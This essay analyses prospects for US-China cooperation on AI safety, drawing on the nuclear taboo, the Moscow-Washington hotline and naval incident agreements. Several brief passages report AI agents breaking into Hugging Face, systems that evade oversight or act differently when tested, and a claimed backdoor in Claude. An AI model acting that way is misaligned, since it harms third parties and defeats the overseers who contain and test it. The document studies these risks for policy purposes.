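In the 1950s, many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". But no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to what she calls the nuclear taboo. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) defines the taboo as a prohibition, in practice though not in law, on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, not the non-use itself.

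The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that governments hold back from using nuclear weapons because they fear retaliation. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) gives several cases that this does not explain well. The United States at first had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and then an overwhelming advantage over the Soviet Union. In 1991 it fought Iraq without using them, although Iraq had none. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Tannenwald argues that no explanation is complete without the taboo, though she does not claim that it explains everything and accepts that luck played a part.

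But fear of retaliation is only one kind of self-interest. An American president might have not used nuclear weapons against Iraq because conventional bombs were enough, or because a nuclear attack would have encouraged other countries to build their own. The history of the taboo supports Tannenwald, though. Anti-nuclear campaigners, the UN and states without nuclear weapons promoted it for years while the American government resisted, so it probably did not exist only for the convenience of the powerful.

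Tannenwald also argues that people had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and then defend it when engineers developed smaller nuclear weapons that blurred it. She therefore disputes the idea that "no nuclear weapons" was a focal point that already existed for governments to find. If she is right, people may also have to argue for a line on AI before it is obvious enough for governments to coordinate on.

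Other evidence suggests that the taboo is weaker than she thinks, at least among the public. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and that their answers depended largely on whether the weapons would be militarily useful. Leaders may feel the taboo more strongly than voters do, but the result weakens the case for relying on public opinion to enforce a norm.

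The nuclear record is reasonably good evidence that a norm can change what leaders regard as their interest. It is much weaker evidence that interest would have failed without the norm, because deterrence also restrained the superpowers for most of that period. AI is also a harder case, because a broken pledge on human control would be much less visible than a nuclear explosion.

### Bargains that became habits

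People who think mutual interest can suffice can reply that governments often cooperate first and develop norms later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because neither wanted an accidental war. They agreed on rules for encounters between their warships in 1972 because both navies wanted to stop dangerous manoeuvres. Both arrangements became routine with repetition.

Finnemore and Sikkink write that repeated dealings can create habits of trust, which can then change what people think is right, and they suggest that confidence-building measures and Track Two talks may work this way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular,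 the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. None of these conditions requires prior agreement on principles.

Norms could also take too long to form. The nuclear taboo was still tentative in the early 1960s, more than fifteen years after Hiroshima. Some American AI companies expect AI to begin improving itself soon. If they are right, governments that waited that long for norms might have no rules during the most dangerous years. This is an objection only to waiting, since the two governments could open the incident channel now and work on definitions while they use it.

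Agreements also don't always become regular practice. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Washington and Beijing announced a similar line in 1998. But calls on it went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

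The unanswered calls fit both an explanation based on norms and one based on interest. In the first, the two sides understood the line differently. The Americans saw answering as a normal precaution in a crisis, while Chinese leaders may have seen it as a concession to the side they blamed for causing it. In the second, Beijing had less need to answer because neither crisis was likely to lead to nuclear war.

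### Shocks and ambiguity

The two views predict much the same thing in quiet times, when keeping a line open is easy and nobody has to interpret a doubtful case. They differ when an unclear event happens during a crisis. Suppose the port of Shanghai stops working during a standoff over Taiwan, investigators find an American-made AI agent in its control system, and US officials call to say it was an accident.

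If interest needs norms, Beijing may well ignore or disbelieve a call from Washington explaining an accident. The two governments have never agreed on what an accident is or what they owe each other after one, and Chinese leaders may worry that answering will look weak. If mutual interest is enough, Beijing should answer and listen, because the explanation is most useful when war is close. Both governments would still want to avoid a war, and the disagreement is about whether that shared interest can guide them when they cannot tell what has happened or what the other side intends.

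## Where the two governments' interests coincide and where they clash

Washington and Beijing both say they want AI to be safe and under human control, but they can say so without giving anything up. Their interests overlap more on some AI issues than on others, so it is more useful to compare what each government wants from the other on each issue and who would bear the burden.

An overlap in interests is real if each government gains from the other's restraint and loses little by restraining itself. It is partial if they want the same result but disagree about how to get it or who should bear the burden. It is only verbal if they use similar words but expect little from each other.

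### What published documents show

Siddiqui and colleagues read their 30 Chinese and 14 American documents line by line in the original languages and tagged passages by the risk or policy they discussed. This produced 241 Chinese passages and 189 American ones. They rated the overlap on each subject as strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed but with important differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings.

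The overlap was strong on only two risks, unreliable systems and users not knowing enough about the systems they deal with. It was also strong on two policies, using AI to improve safety and consulting outside groups such as companies and academics. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities (such as helping to build weapons), model testing, outside audits and licensing. It was weak on liability and on "input controls", which restrict the data and computing power that go into AI and include chip controls.

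Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss testing models for national security risks and keeping dangerous ones away from non-state actors, but leave ordinary product safety to technical standards bodies.

The ratings are a poor guide to where the governments need an agreement, because the strongest overlap is on subjects that each country can deal with alone. An American regulator, for example, can demand reliable products whatever China does. The study also partly compares American officials with Chinese businesses, since government agencies wrote 161 of the 189 American passages and companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. It included two Chinese draft laws that scholars had written and the government had not adopted.

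Two members of the team rated each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team did not measure how consistently its members tagged the passages. The team acknowledged that documents may not show how governments carry out their policies. Governments also tend not to publish what they would refuse to give up. The study is therefore better evidence of what officials could comfortably discuss than of what either side would concede.

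### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Both governments cite misuse by non-state actors as a reason to talk. It was Bessent's main concern in May. According to Xiao, Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that countries should "prevent abuses and malicious use" of AI, and the chair's statement there called for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Xi also raised misuse with Trump in September. Daily Sabah reported that three people briefed on preparations for the Shenzhen summit said officials planned to discuss safeguards against misuse.

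The shared interest is clearest on biological weapons. An engineered disease would spread across borders, and neither government gains if a private group learns to make one. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that the two countries understood the problem differently. The Biden order focused on how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find online. A benchmark from CAICT, a Chinese research institute linked to the state, classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft of a safety standard, then removed the mention from a later draft.

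Developers would bear most of the burden of restraint, because they would have to filter their models' answers or hold some models back. This is hardest for companies that release open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards after downloading a model. Many of those companies are Chinese. Even so, the two governments' interests overlap on biological weapons, because neither has much use for the capability it would be denying to others.

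Cyberattacks are a harder subject because both governments want cyber capabilities for themselves. Xiao suggests a list of critical infrastructure that each side would treat as protected, and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Both governments could easily apply such lists to criminals, but each would also have to decide whether to apply them to its own intelligence agencies.

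The two sides also disagree about where the danger comes from. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Bessent as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That is an exaggeration, since agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Both governments want to stop criminals, but their interests on cyberattacks only partly coincide because Washington puts most of the blame on Chinese products.

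### AI agents acting outside their instructions

Bessent has named runaway agents as a main risk, and Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing lists loss of control among the risks no country can handle alone. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, but found that American documents discuss such systems much more.

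The governments also disagree about who is causing the problem. The Los Angeles Times reported that China says it wants specialised AI for industry and does not want to build a general "superintelligence". China sees the threat as coming from American companies that pursue general AI with little government supervision, which would mean that the Americans should do most of the holding back.

Preventing escapes is less of a sacrifice than slowing development, and companies have their own reasons to do it, since an agent that attacks strangers exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, which China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanging technical methods for this work. Engineers could compare ways to build test environments that models cannot escape, or to test models that behave differently when they recognise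 a test. He pointed out that neither government would have to accept binding limits first.

Both governments therefore have an interest in containing agents. Their interests coincide only partly if containment means delaying the most capable models, because American companies would probably lose the most from the delay and the Chinese government considers the danger less urgent.

### Nuclear command and other military uses

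Both governments have accepted that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sun wants to build on this by encouraging Britain, France and Russia to accept the same principle, and by going through nuclear command systems step by step to identify where AI creates risks. But he calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications "unrealistic", and thinks the two sides should also consider AI's benefits.

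His position shows that the shared interest is narrow, covering the launch decision but not the rest of the nuclear system. Governments give up very little by keeping a person in charge of that decision. Restricting the software that detects incoming missiles could be a much larger sacrifice, especially for a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike. China may have more reason to fear this because its arsenal is smaller.

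For other military uses of AI, Bessent says the presidents agreed that humans must be involved in major operations. Meanwhile, the United States is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Frudd reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to develop the armed forces' AI and drone capabilities. This is consistent with the pledge as long as people still decide on major operations, but it suggests that Washington wants to automate much of the military activity below that level. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and skills in the American armed forces have not passed.

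Sun advises the two governments to deepen their existing agreement on principles and not to rush into detailed military talks. That may be realistic, but it would not address most military uses of AI. Brookings had earlier made the more practical suggestion of common expectations for testing AI-enabled weapons before forces use them. Following these would slow both armed forces somewhat, and each would worry about revealing weaknesses. For now, the two governments' interests do overlap on the decision to start a major operation, but their agreement on the fighting that follows is mostly verbal.

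### Testing before release

Both governments accept the basic idea of testing models before release. Bessent has put testing on the agenda, and China already requires some services to pass assessments. According to Xiao, an American executive order and a presidential memorandum in June 2026 encouraged evaluations of frontier models.

The United States and China have wanted to test AI models for different things. In the documents that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, the Americans were more concerned with whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the Chinese with whether it produced politically sensitive content. American companies had promised outside testing, while a paper from China's Alibaba treated such testing as an option for firms that could not test their own systems. Chinese laboratories have since begun to test for extreme risks too, so the difference has probably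 narrowed.

The two governments would give up fairly little by sharing test methods, although a test for dangerous knowledge can reveal what the tester fears and how to draw that knowledge out of a model. They would give up far more by accepting a rule that could stop a company from releasing a model. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That is Trump's account of Xi's view, and he did not say which rules he considered moderate.

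James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings discussion that arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage. The two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. The governments can therefore agree to compare testing methods, but they cannot yet agree on what should happen when a model fails.

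### Open-weight models

Open-weight models divide the two governments more than any other safety issue, because restraint would fall mainly on China. Xiao reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models and open-weight systems. Bessent told CNBC that the growing number of foreign models was "predominantly Chinese" and called Chinese models dangerous. Chinese officials wanted to know whether Washington would restrict these models. Sun presents open-source technology as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, which fits Beijing's diplomacy at the UN.

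Security is a good reason for caution about open models. A company can close an abusive customer's account, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. This should concern Beijing as well, since criminals in China can download the same files. But open models also help defenders. According to Xiao, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents in July.

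American companies would also benefit commercially if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said that Chinese developers need not match American companies everywhere to influence the world market, and that stronger competition tends to shift AI's gains from developers to users. Beijing therefore has some reason to suspect that American warnings about open weights also protect American profits. Both sides could endorse "responsible release", one of the subjects Xiao proposes for the talks, but they would now mean different things by it.

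### Jobs and children

Xiao considers jobs, education and child protection the least politically sensitive subjects, and perhaps the easiest place for the governments to show goodwill. He says both governments have expressed growing concern about children. Sun adds that automation could cause lasting unemployment in both countries, and suggests that they discuss education and retraining. Bessent's public descriptions of the dialogue have focused on security, so there is less evidence that Washington wants these subjects on the agenda.

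Each government can protect its own workers without the other's restraint. If China retrains people who lose office jobs, the United States gains or loses little, and each country pays for its own programmes. Children's safety is slightly different because an app from one country can be popular with children in the other, but each government can regulate apps in its own market. On these issues, the two governments' interests overlap mostly in what they say, because there is little to bargain over. Talks might still produce useful ideas and a friendlier atmosphere.

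| Issue | What Washington says it wants | What Beijing says it wants | Who would bear the cost of restraint | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | To keep powerful models from non-state actors | Joint action against misuse, including by terrorists | Developers, especially of open-weight models | Real |
| Cyberattacks | Protection from criminals and from Chinese models | Joint action against criminal misuse | Developers, and intelligence agencies if limits apply to them | Partial |
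| Agents outside their instructions | Warning of runaway agents | AI under human control | Developers of the most capable agents, probably mostly American | Real for containment, partial for delay |
| AI in nuclear command | Human control of nuclear use | The same | Very little for launch decisions, more for warning systems | Real but narrow |
| Other military AI | Human involvement in major actions | AI under human control | Both armed forces, through slower decisions | Real for starting major operations, mostly verbal for combat |
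| Testing before release | An exchange of testing methods | Technical discussions | Developers, through delays and disclosure | Partial |
| Open-weight models | Protection from dangerous foreign models | Freedom to share technology widely | Mainly Chinese companies | Only verbal |
| Jobs and children | Little in the published agenda | Scholars in Beijing propose cooperation | Each country at home | Mostly verbal |

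### Staying ahead

After the Shenzhen summit, CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate with China on military AI while trying to win the technology race. According to Frudd, he said the two were separate matters and that in the race "We must stay ahead". In Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026), he describes American laboratories as the country's shield against foreign AI and says they need constant innovation and the best chips to keep their lead.

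This argument is reasonable for cyber defence, where a company with a stronger model may find a weakness in a hospital's software before an attacker does. But a lead does not protect against accidents in the leading company's own laboratory, and it may make them more likely if the company hurries. Beijing can use the same reasoning to justify catching up, so the argument gives both governments a reason to race.

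The size of the American lead is also unclear. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with about 15 per cent earlier in the year. Trump had put the lead at a year or more. Both could be right, because a few points on a test can take months to gain and companies do not release all their best models. But if the gap is closing as quickly as the estimate suggests, Washington will probably become more protective of its advantage in chips.

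### The chip rule of November 2026

Training and running advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and American export controls limit which of them Chinese companies can buy. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips. Trump suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

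Chinese companies had found a way around the limits on purchases. In 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies based in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became major importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies could apparently rent computing time there on chips they could not lawfully buy.

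The new rule, which BIS filed on 16 November 2026, targets this practice. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send covered chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or several other countries. The threshold, which applies to one data centre or several linked ones, is roughly the maximum computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

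The rule can also apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts providing the restricted access. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

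BIS maintains that its 2023 rule had prohibited these rentals all along, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had told companies its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill in Congress that would have given it the authority to regulate this. Even people who favour the rule might worry about the effect on the talks. If a Chinese company followed American guidance and then learned that Washington considered its conduct a violation, Beijing would have a reason to ask for very precise wording in any AI agreement.

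### Distillation and threatened sanctions

Distillation is another way to make up for scarce chips. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's files, and can gain some of the stronger model's abilities with less computing than the original developer used.

Xiao reports that the accusations grew after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to American models. Politicians and officials in Washington argued about whether Chinese firms had distilled leading American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies. Xiao writes that China's Ministry of Commerce accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

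Bessent said officials were finding American watermarks on Chinese models. These could be good evidence of distillation, but they are not conclusive, because a model can also pick up traces of another model from the AI-generated text that is now common on the internet. Even if distillation were proven, it would still be unclear how much of the Chinese model's ability came from it.

The dispute matters for the talks because the companies that might face sanctions also employ the engineers who would have to discuss safety. A Chinese developer that explains how it trained a model, or why the model failed a test, might give Washington evidence against itself. American companies that think China is copying their models will be reluctant to explain how their safeguards work. Xiao argues that experts need protection from political and legal consequences before they can talk openly, and sanctions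 would make that protection harder to provide.

Each country is suspicious of the other's products. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then stopped its employees from using Claude. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power equipment on security grounds.

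### Security or containment

BIS (2026) says it wants to ensure sensitive technologies "are not exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security". American officials make a similar case for working with allies. VOA (2026) reported that, days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. When the State Department launched the initiative behind the declaration, it said the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country.

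Beijing sees the controls as another American attempt to contain China's rise, according to the Los Angeles Times. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the supply-chain declaration by saying that China opposed closed and exclusive groups. Ambassador Xie Feng was more diplomatic in New York, saying that "China and the United States stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation", as quoted in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group thought Beijing was watching for a move "from strategic stability to strategic containment", which he said would be "a big shift".

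Parts of the controls support each description. They allow China to buy the H200, and the new rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. A government that wanted to cripple the whole Chinese economy would not make these exceptions. But the rule applies to companies based in China whether or not they have any connection to the military. Trump also suggested that China could have Blackwell chips once they are out of date, which fits a policy of keeping China behind better than one of denying it a particular weapon.

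Much of the disagreement is about whether a country can be secure without leading in AI. If Washington believes it cannot, it will treat slowing China down as a security measure, and China will see this as containment however Washington describes it.

### Whether chips belong in the talks

American officials say that export controls are not up for negotiation. Brookings had already recommended leaving them out when the Geneva talks were being prepared, arguing that trying to settle them there would be a "nonstarter". It advised the Americans, for their part, not to use the dialogue to condemn China's use of AI for surveillance at home. Otherwise each side would spend the meetings on complaints the other had no intention of addressing.

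The separation also prevents either side from using safety as leverage. If Washington offered better chips in return for Chinese warnings about escaped agents, Beijing would have a reason to withhold warnings until the chips arrived. American negotiators might not be able to deliver such a deal anyway. Trump described two views within his administration, one that "you don't want to insult China" and another that favoured doing whatever was necessary. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, CNA reported, and lawmakers were already pressing for tighter controls.

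So far, the two governments have kept talking despite export controls. Bo Zhengyuan of the research firm Plenum told Daily Sabah that neither side had an interest in letting them spoil the summit, and he was right. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese readout. Xi said that disagreements the two sides could not settle immediately should be "managed constructively", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

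But the separation suits Washington better than Beijing, because it excludes China's main complaint from discussion and leaves in place the American policy that caused it. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the controls were "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" and that Chinese officials would certainly bring them up. The subjects are also harder to keep apart because Bessent and He Lifeng handle both AI safety and trade.

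Beijing can also respond outside the AI talks. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, whose industry needs them, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. If China let the ban return in response to the chip rule, the dispute could easily spread to the AI dialogue. Daily Sabah's sources did not say what was delaying the incident channel, so it would be unfair to blame the delay on chips.

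On balance, the separation makes sense for incident warnings and the exchange of testing methods. China gains from both even if it never gets another American chip, and neither government has to give up much. The separation would be very hard to maintain in a negotiation over limits on how powerful AI systems may become. The chip rule affects how soon Chinese companies can reach any given limit, so China would almost certainly ask for access to chips in return. Washington would then have to decide whether it wanted the limit more than the controls.

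## How earlier agreements based on mutual interest have fared

Washington has signed several agreements with rivals because both sides would lose from an accident or a misunderstanding, the same reason it now gives for an AI incident channel. Two of its Cold War agreements with Moscow were still in place fifty years later. Its agreements with Beijing have been easier to suspend, and comparing the two groups gives some idea of what agreements based on mutual interest need in order to last.

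### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev bargained over the risk of nuclear war through ordinary diplomatic channels, where some messages took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the two governments then acted quickly. Washington proposed a direct link that December, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August.

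Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested a Moscow-Washington hotline to American officials in 1958, and Kennedy and Khrushchev had both shown interest by 1960, according to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. Despite this shared interest, neither government treated the hotline as urgent, and negotiations stalled until after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

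The agreement was very short. In the text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government promises to keep the line working on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line is for use "in time of emergency", but the text does not define an emergency or oblige anyone to send a message. Despite its title, the memorandum was binding. It entered into force on signature, and the American government published it in its treaty series as the State Department's *Direct communications link* (1963).

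The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson first used the line in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan in the Six-Day War. They had not used it in the three weeks before the war, although the crisis was getting worse and they were exchanging letters by slower means. Once the fighting began, they exchanged 19 messages in six days. Simon and Simon found that Kosygin started every exchange but one.

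The exception came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident alert, because Moscow might have misread the American response to a sudden event and Washington gained by explaining it at once. But the message was easy to send, because the Americans were the victims and had no fault to admit.

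Other messages made matters worse. On 10 June Kosygin threatened military action if Israel did not stop within hours, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. Miller adds that Henry Kissinger used the hotline to pressure Moscow during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, and that Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Simon and Simon also consider the hotline a poor channel for negotiation, since leaders may have to reply before their diplomats and intelligence services can brief them.

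The hotline's long life is therefore better evidence that both governments wanted to keep it than that it made each crisis safer. Keeping it required almost nothing of them, and neither had to reveal a secret or give up a weapon. They gradually replaced the teletype cables and machines, adding satellite links, fax and eventually email.

In 1971, eight years after the hotline began running, Washington and Moscow signed a separate agreement on nuclear accidents. It named some of the occasions for using the line and called for notice of activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand. This supports the argument that two governments can open a channel first and define its uses later. It helped that both governments already recognised the danger of nuclear war without needing to define it.

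### The agreement on incidents at sea

In the mid-1960s the Soviet navy began to challenge American ships across the world's oceans. Soviet crews aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares and shone blinding searchlights at them, while American jets flew low over Soviet vessels. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) recounts how Soviet destroyers collided with the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan on two successive days in May 1967. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that the government consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968 the Johnson administration instead proposed talks, which Moscow took two and a half years to accept.

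The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, and required notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger navigation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each navy was to send information about incidents through its attaché in the other capital, and the two sides were to meet every year to review how the agreement was working. Like the hotline memorandum, the agreement was binding, and the State Department published it in the same series, as *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972).

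The negotiators left out what they could not settle. Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but Washington refused, partly because such limits would have hindered American intelligence gathering. The Soviets accepted general rules of conduct, and the two sides still disagreed about distances 45 years later, as Richard Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute. The encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that the Americans also kept submarines out of the agreement. The remaining issues were narrow enough for naval staff to negotiate in two sessions of nine days each.

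The yearly meetings made up for some of the vagueness. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first, held in Washington in 1973. The American admiral in charge told his delegation to take no interest in secrets and to admit that the Russians might sometimes be right. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, he joked that his people had not finished searching it, and his Soviet counterpart later praised his honesty. The meeting produced a protocol extending the agreement to merchant ships.

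Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to Winkler. In 1983 the secretary of the navy, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". He said the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman disliked most dealings with Moscow, which makes his praise more credible. But much of the evidence comes from American officers who took part in the reviews, and détente probably accounts for some of the early decline.

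The agreement's survival after détente is more impressive. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly harassing the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The delegation went, but it declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital.

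In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US Navy protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped. At the next review, in 1984, the Soviet delegation discussed its navy's behaviour openly. The only long delay of those years was a six-month one in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany.

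The agreement has worked less well since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Moss describes Russian attack aircraft flying close to American destroyers in 2016 and 2017, once within 200 yards of the USS Porter at more than 500 knots. The reviews have sometimes stopped for several years, but the two navies met again in 2017, 2019 and 2021, and the agreement was still in force in late 2023, well into the war in Ukraine.

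### Why the naval agreement lasted

The US Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) says the INCSEA agreement "codified the mutual interest of both sides" in safety. Both sides did have that interest, but the Soviet navy had other reasons to value the agreement. It was the junior service in the Soviet armed forces and weaker than the US Navy. The agreement made it the only Soviet service with a formal relationship with its American counterpart, and required the Americans to treat it as an equal. Moscow also had a growing merchant fleet to protect and, according to one Soviet captain, senior officers worried about the judgement of their young commanders.

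These reasons helped sustain the agreement when safety alone might not have been enough. In 1980, Soviet delegates kept telling the Americans that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. An organisation that gains status from an agreement will defend it within its own government, and the AI incident channel may not yet have such a defender.

Law and custom helped too. Both navies already accepted the 1958 Convention on the High Seas and the rules for avoiding collisions, and the 1972 agreement required their captains to follow them, so a captain who cut across another ship's bow knew which rule he was breaking. The agreement is therefore a poor example of mutual interest working without norms, even though mutual interest led the two sides to negotiate. Washington and Beijing have no equivalent body of rules on AI agents to cite.

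The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang is less positive about the agreement. After studying American records of the negotiation, he concluded that each government mainly wanted fewer incidents on terms that suited its own strategy, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. But a safety agreement may not be able to do more than that. The superpowers remained enemies, and their ships still collided in the Black Sea in 1988 during a dispute over territorial waters, but they found ways to discuss such events.

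### Copies of the naval agreement with China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed to hold yearly consultations on maritime safety. Winkler, who advised the American delegation, wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 that many provisions came from the 1972 agreement. The Americans avoided the words "incidents at sea" because they sounded like the Cold War. Three years later, in April 2001, an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The consultations neither prevented the collision nor resolved the dispute that followed.

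The ministries added a memorandum on air and sea encounters in November 2014. It repeated existing international rules, adopted radio signals that 21 Pacific navies had endorsed, and discouraged simulated attacks in wording taken from the 1972 agreement. One annex covered encounters between ships, and a second, added ten months later, covered those between aircraft. The rules were voluntary, with a yearly assessment of incidents under the 1998 consultations, according to Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*.

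The US-China text was more detailed than the agreement with Moscow, but the added detail did not stop dangerous encounters. In 2018, for example, a Chinese destroyer came close to the USS Decatur, and in 2023 a Chinese fighter flew close to an American B-52 bomber.

The main reason is probably that the two governments want different things in the waters near China. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that Washington and Moscow shared an interest in free access to the oceans, while American and Chinese views of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. China claims more control over foreign military activity within 200 miles of its coast than the United States accepts. The American admiral Samuel Paparo thought Beijing was deliberately making encounters tense so that foreign forces would leave.

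If Paparo was right, some danger is useful to Beijing, and an agreement that removed it would mainly help American ships stay. Both sides still share an interest in avoiding war, but that interest is too weak to govern how close a pilot flies on an ordinary day. Similarly, an AI channel that only explains accidents is in both sides' interest, but one that makes one side's risky behaviour safer might not be.

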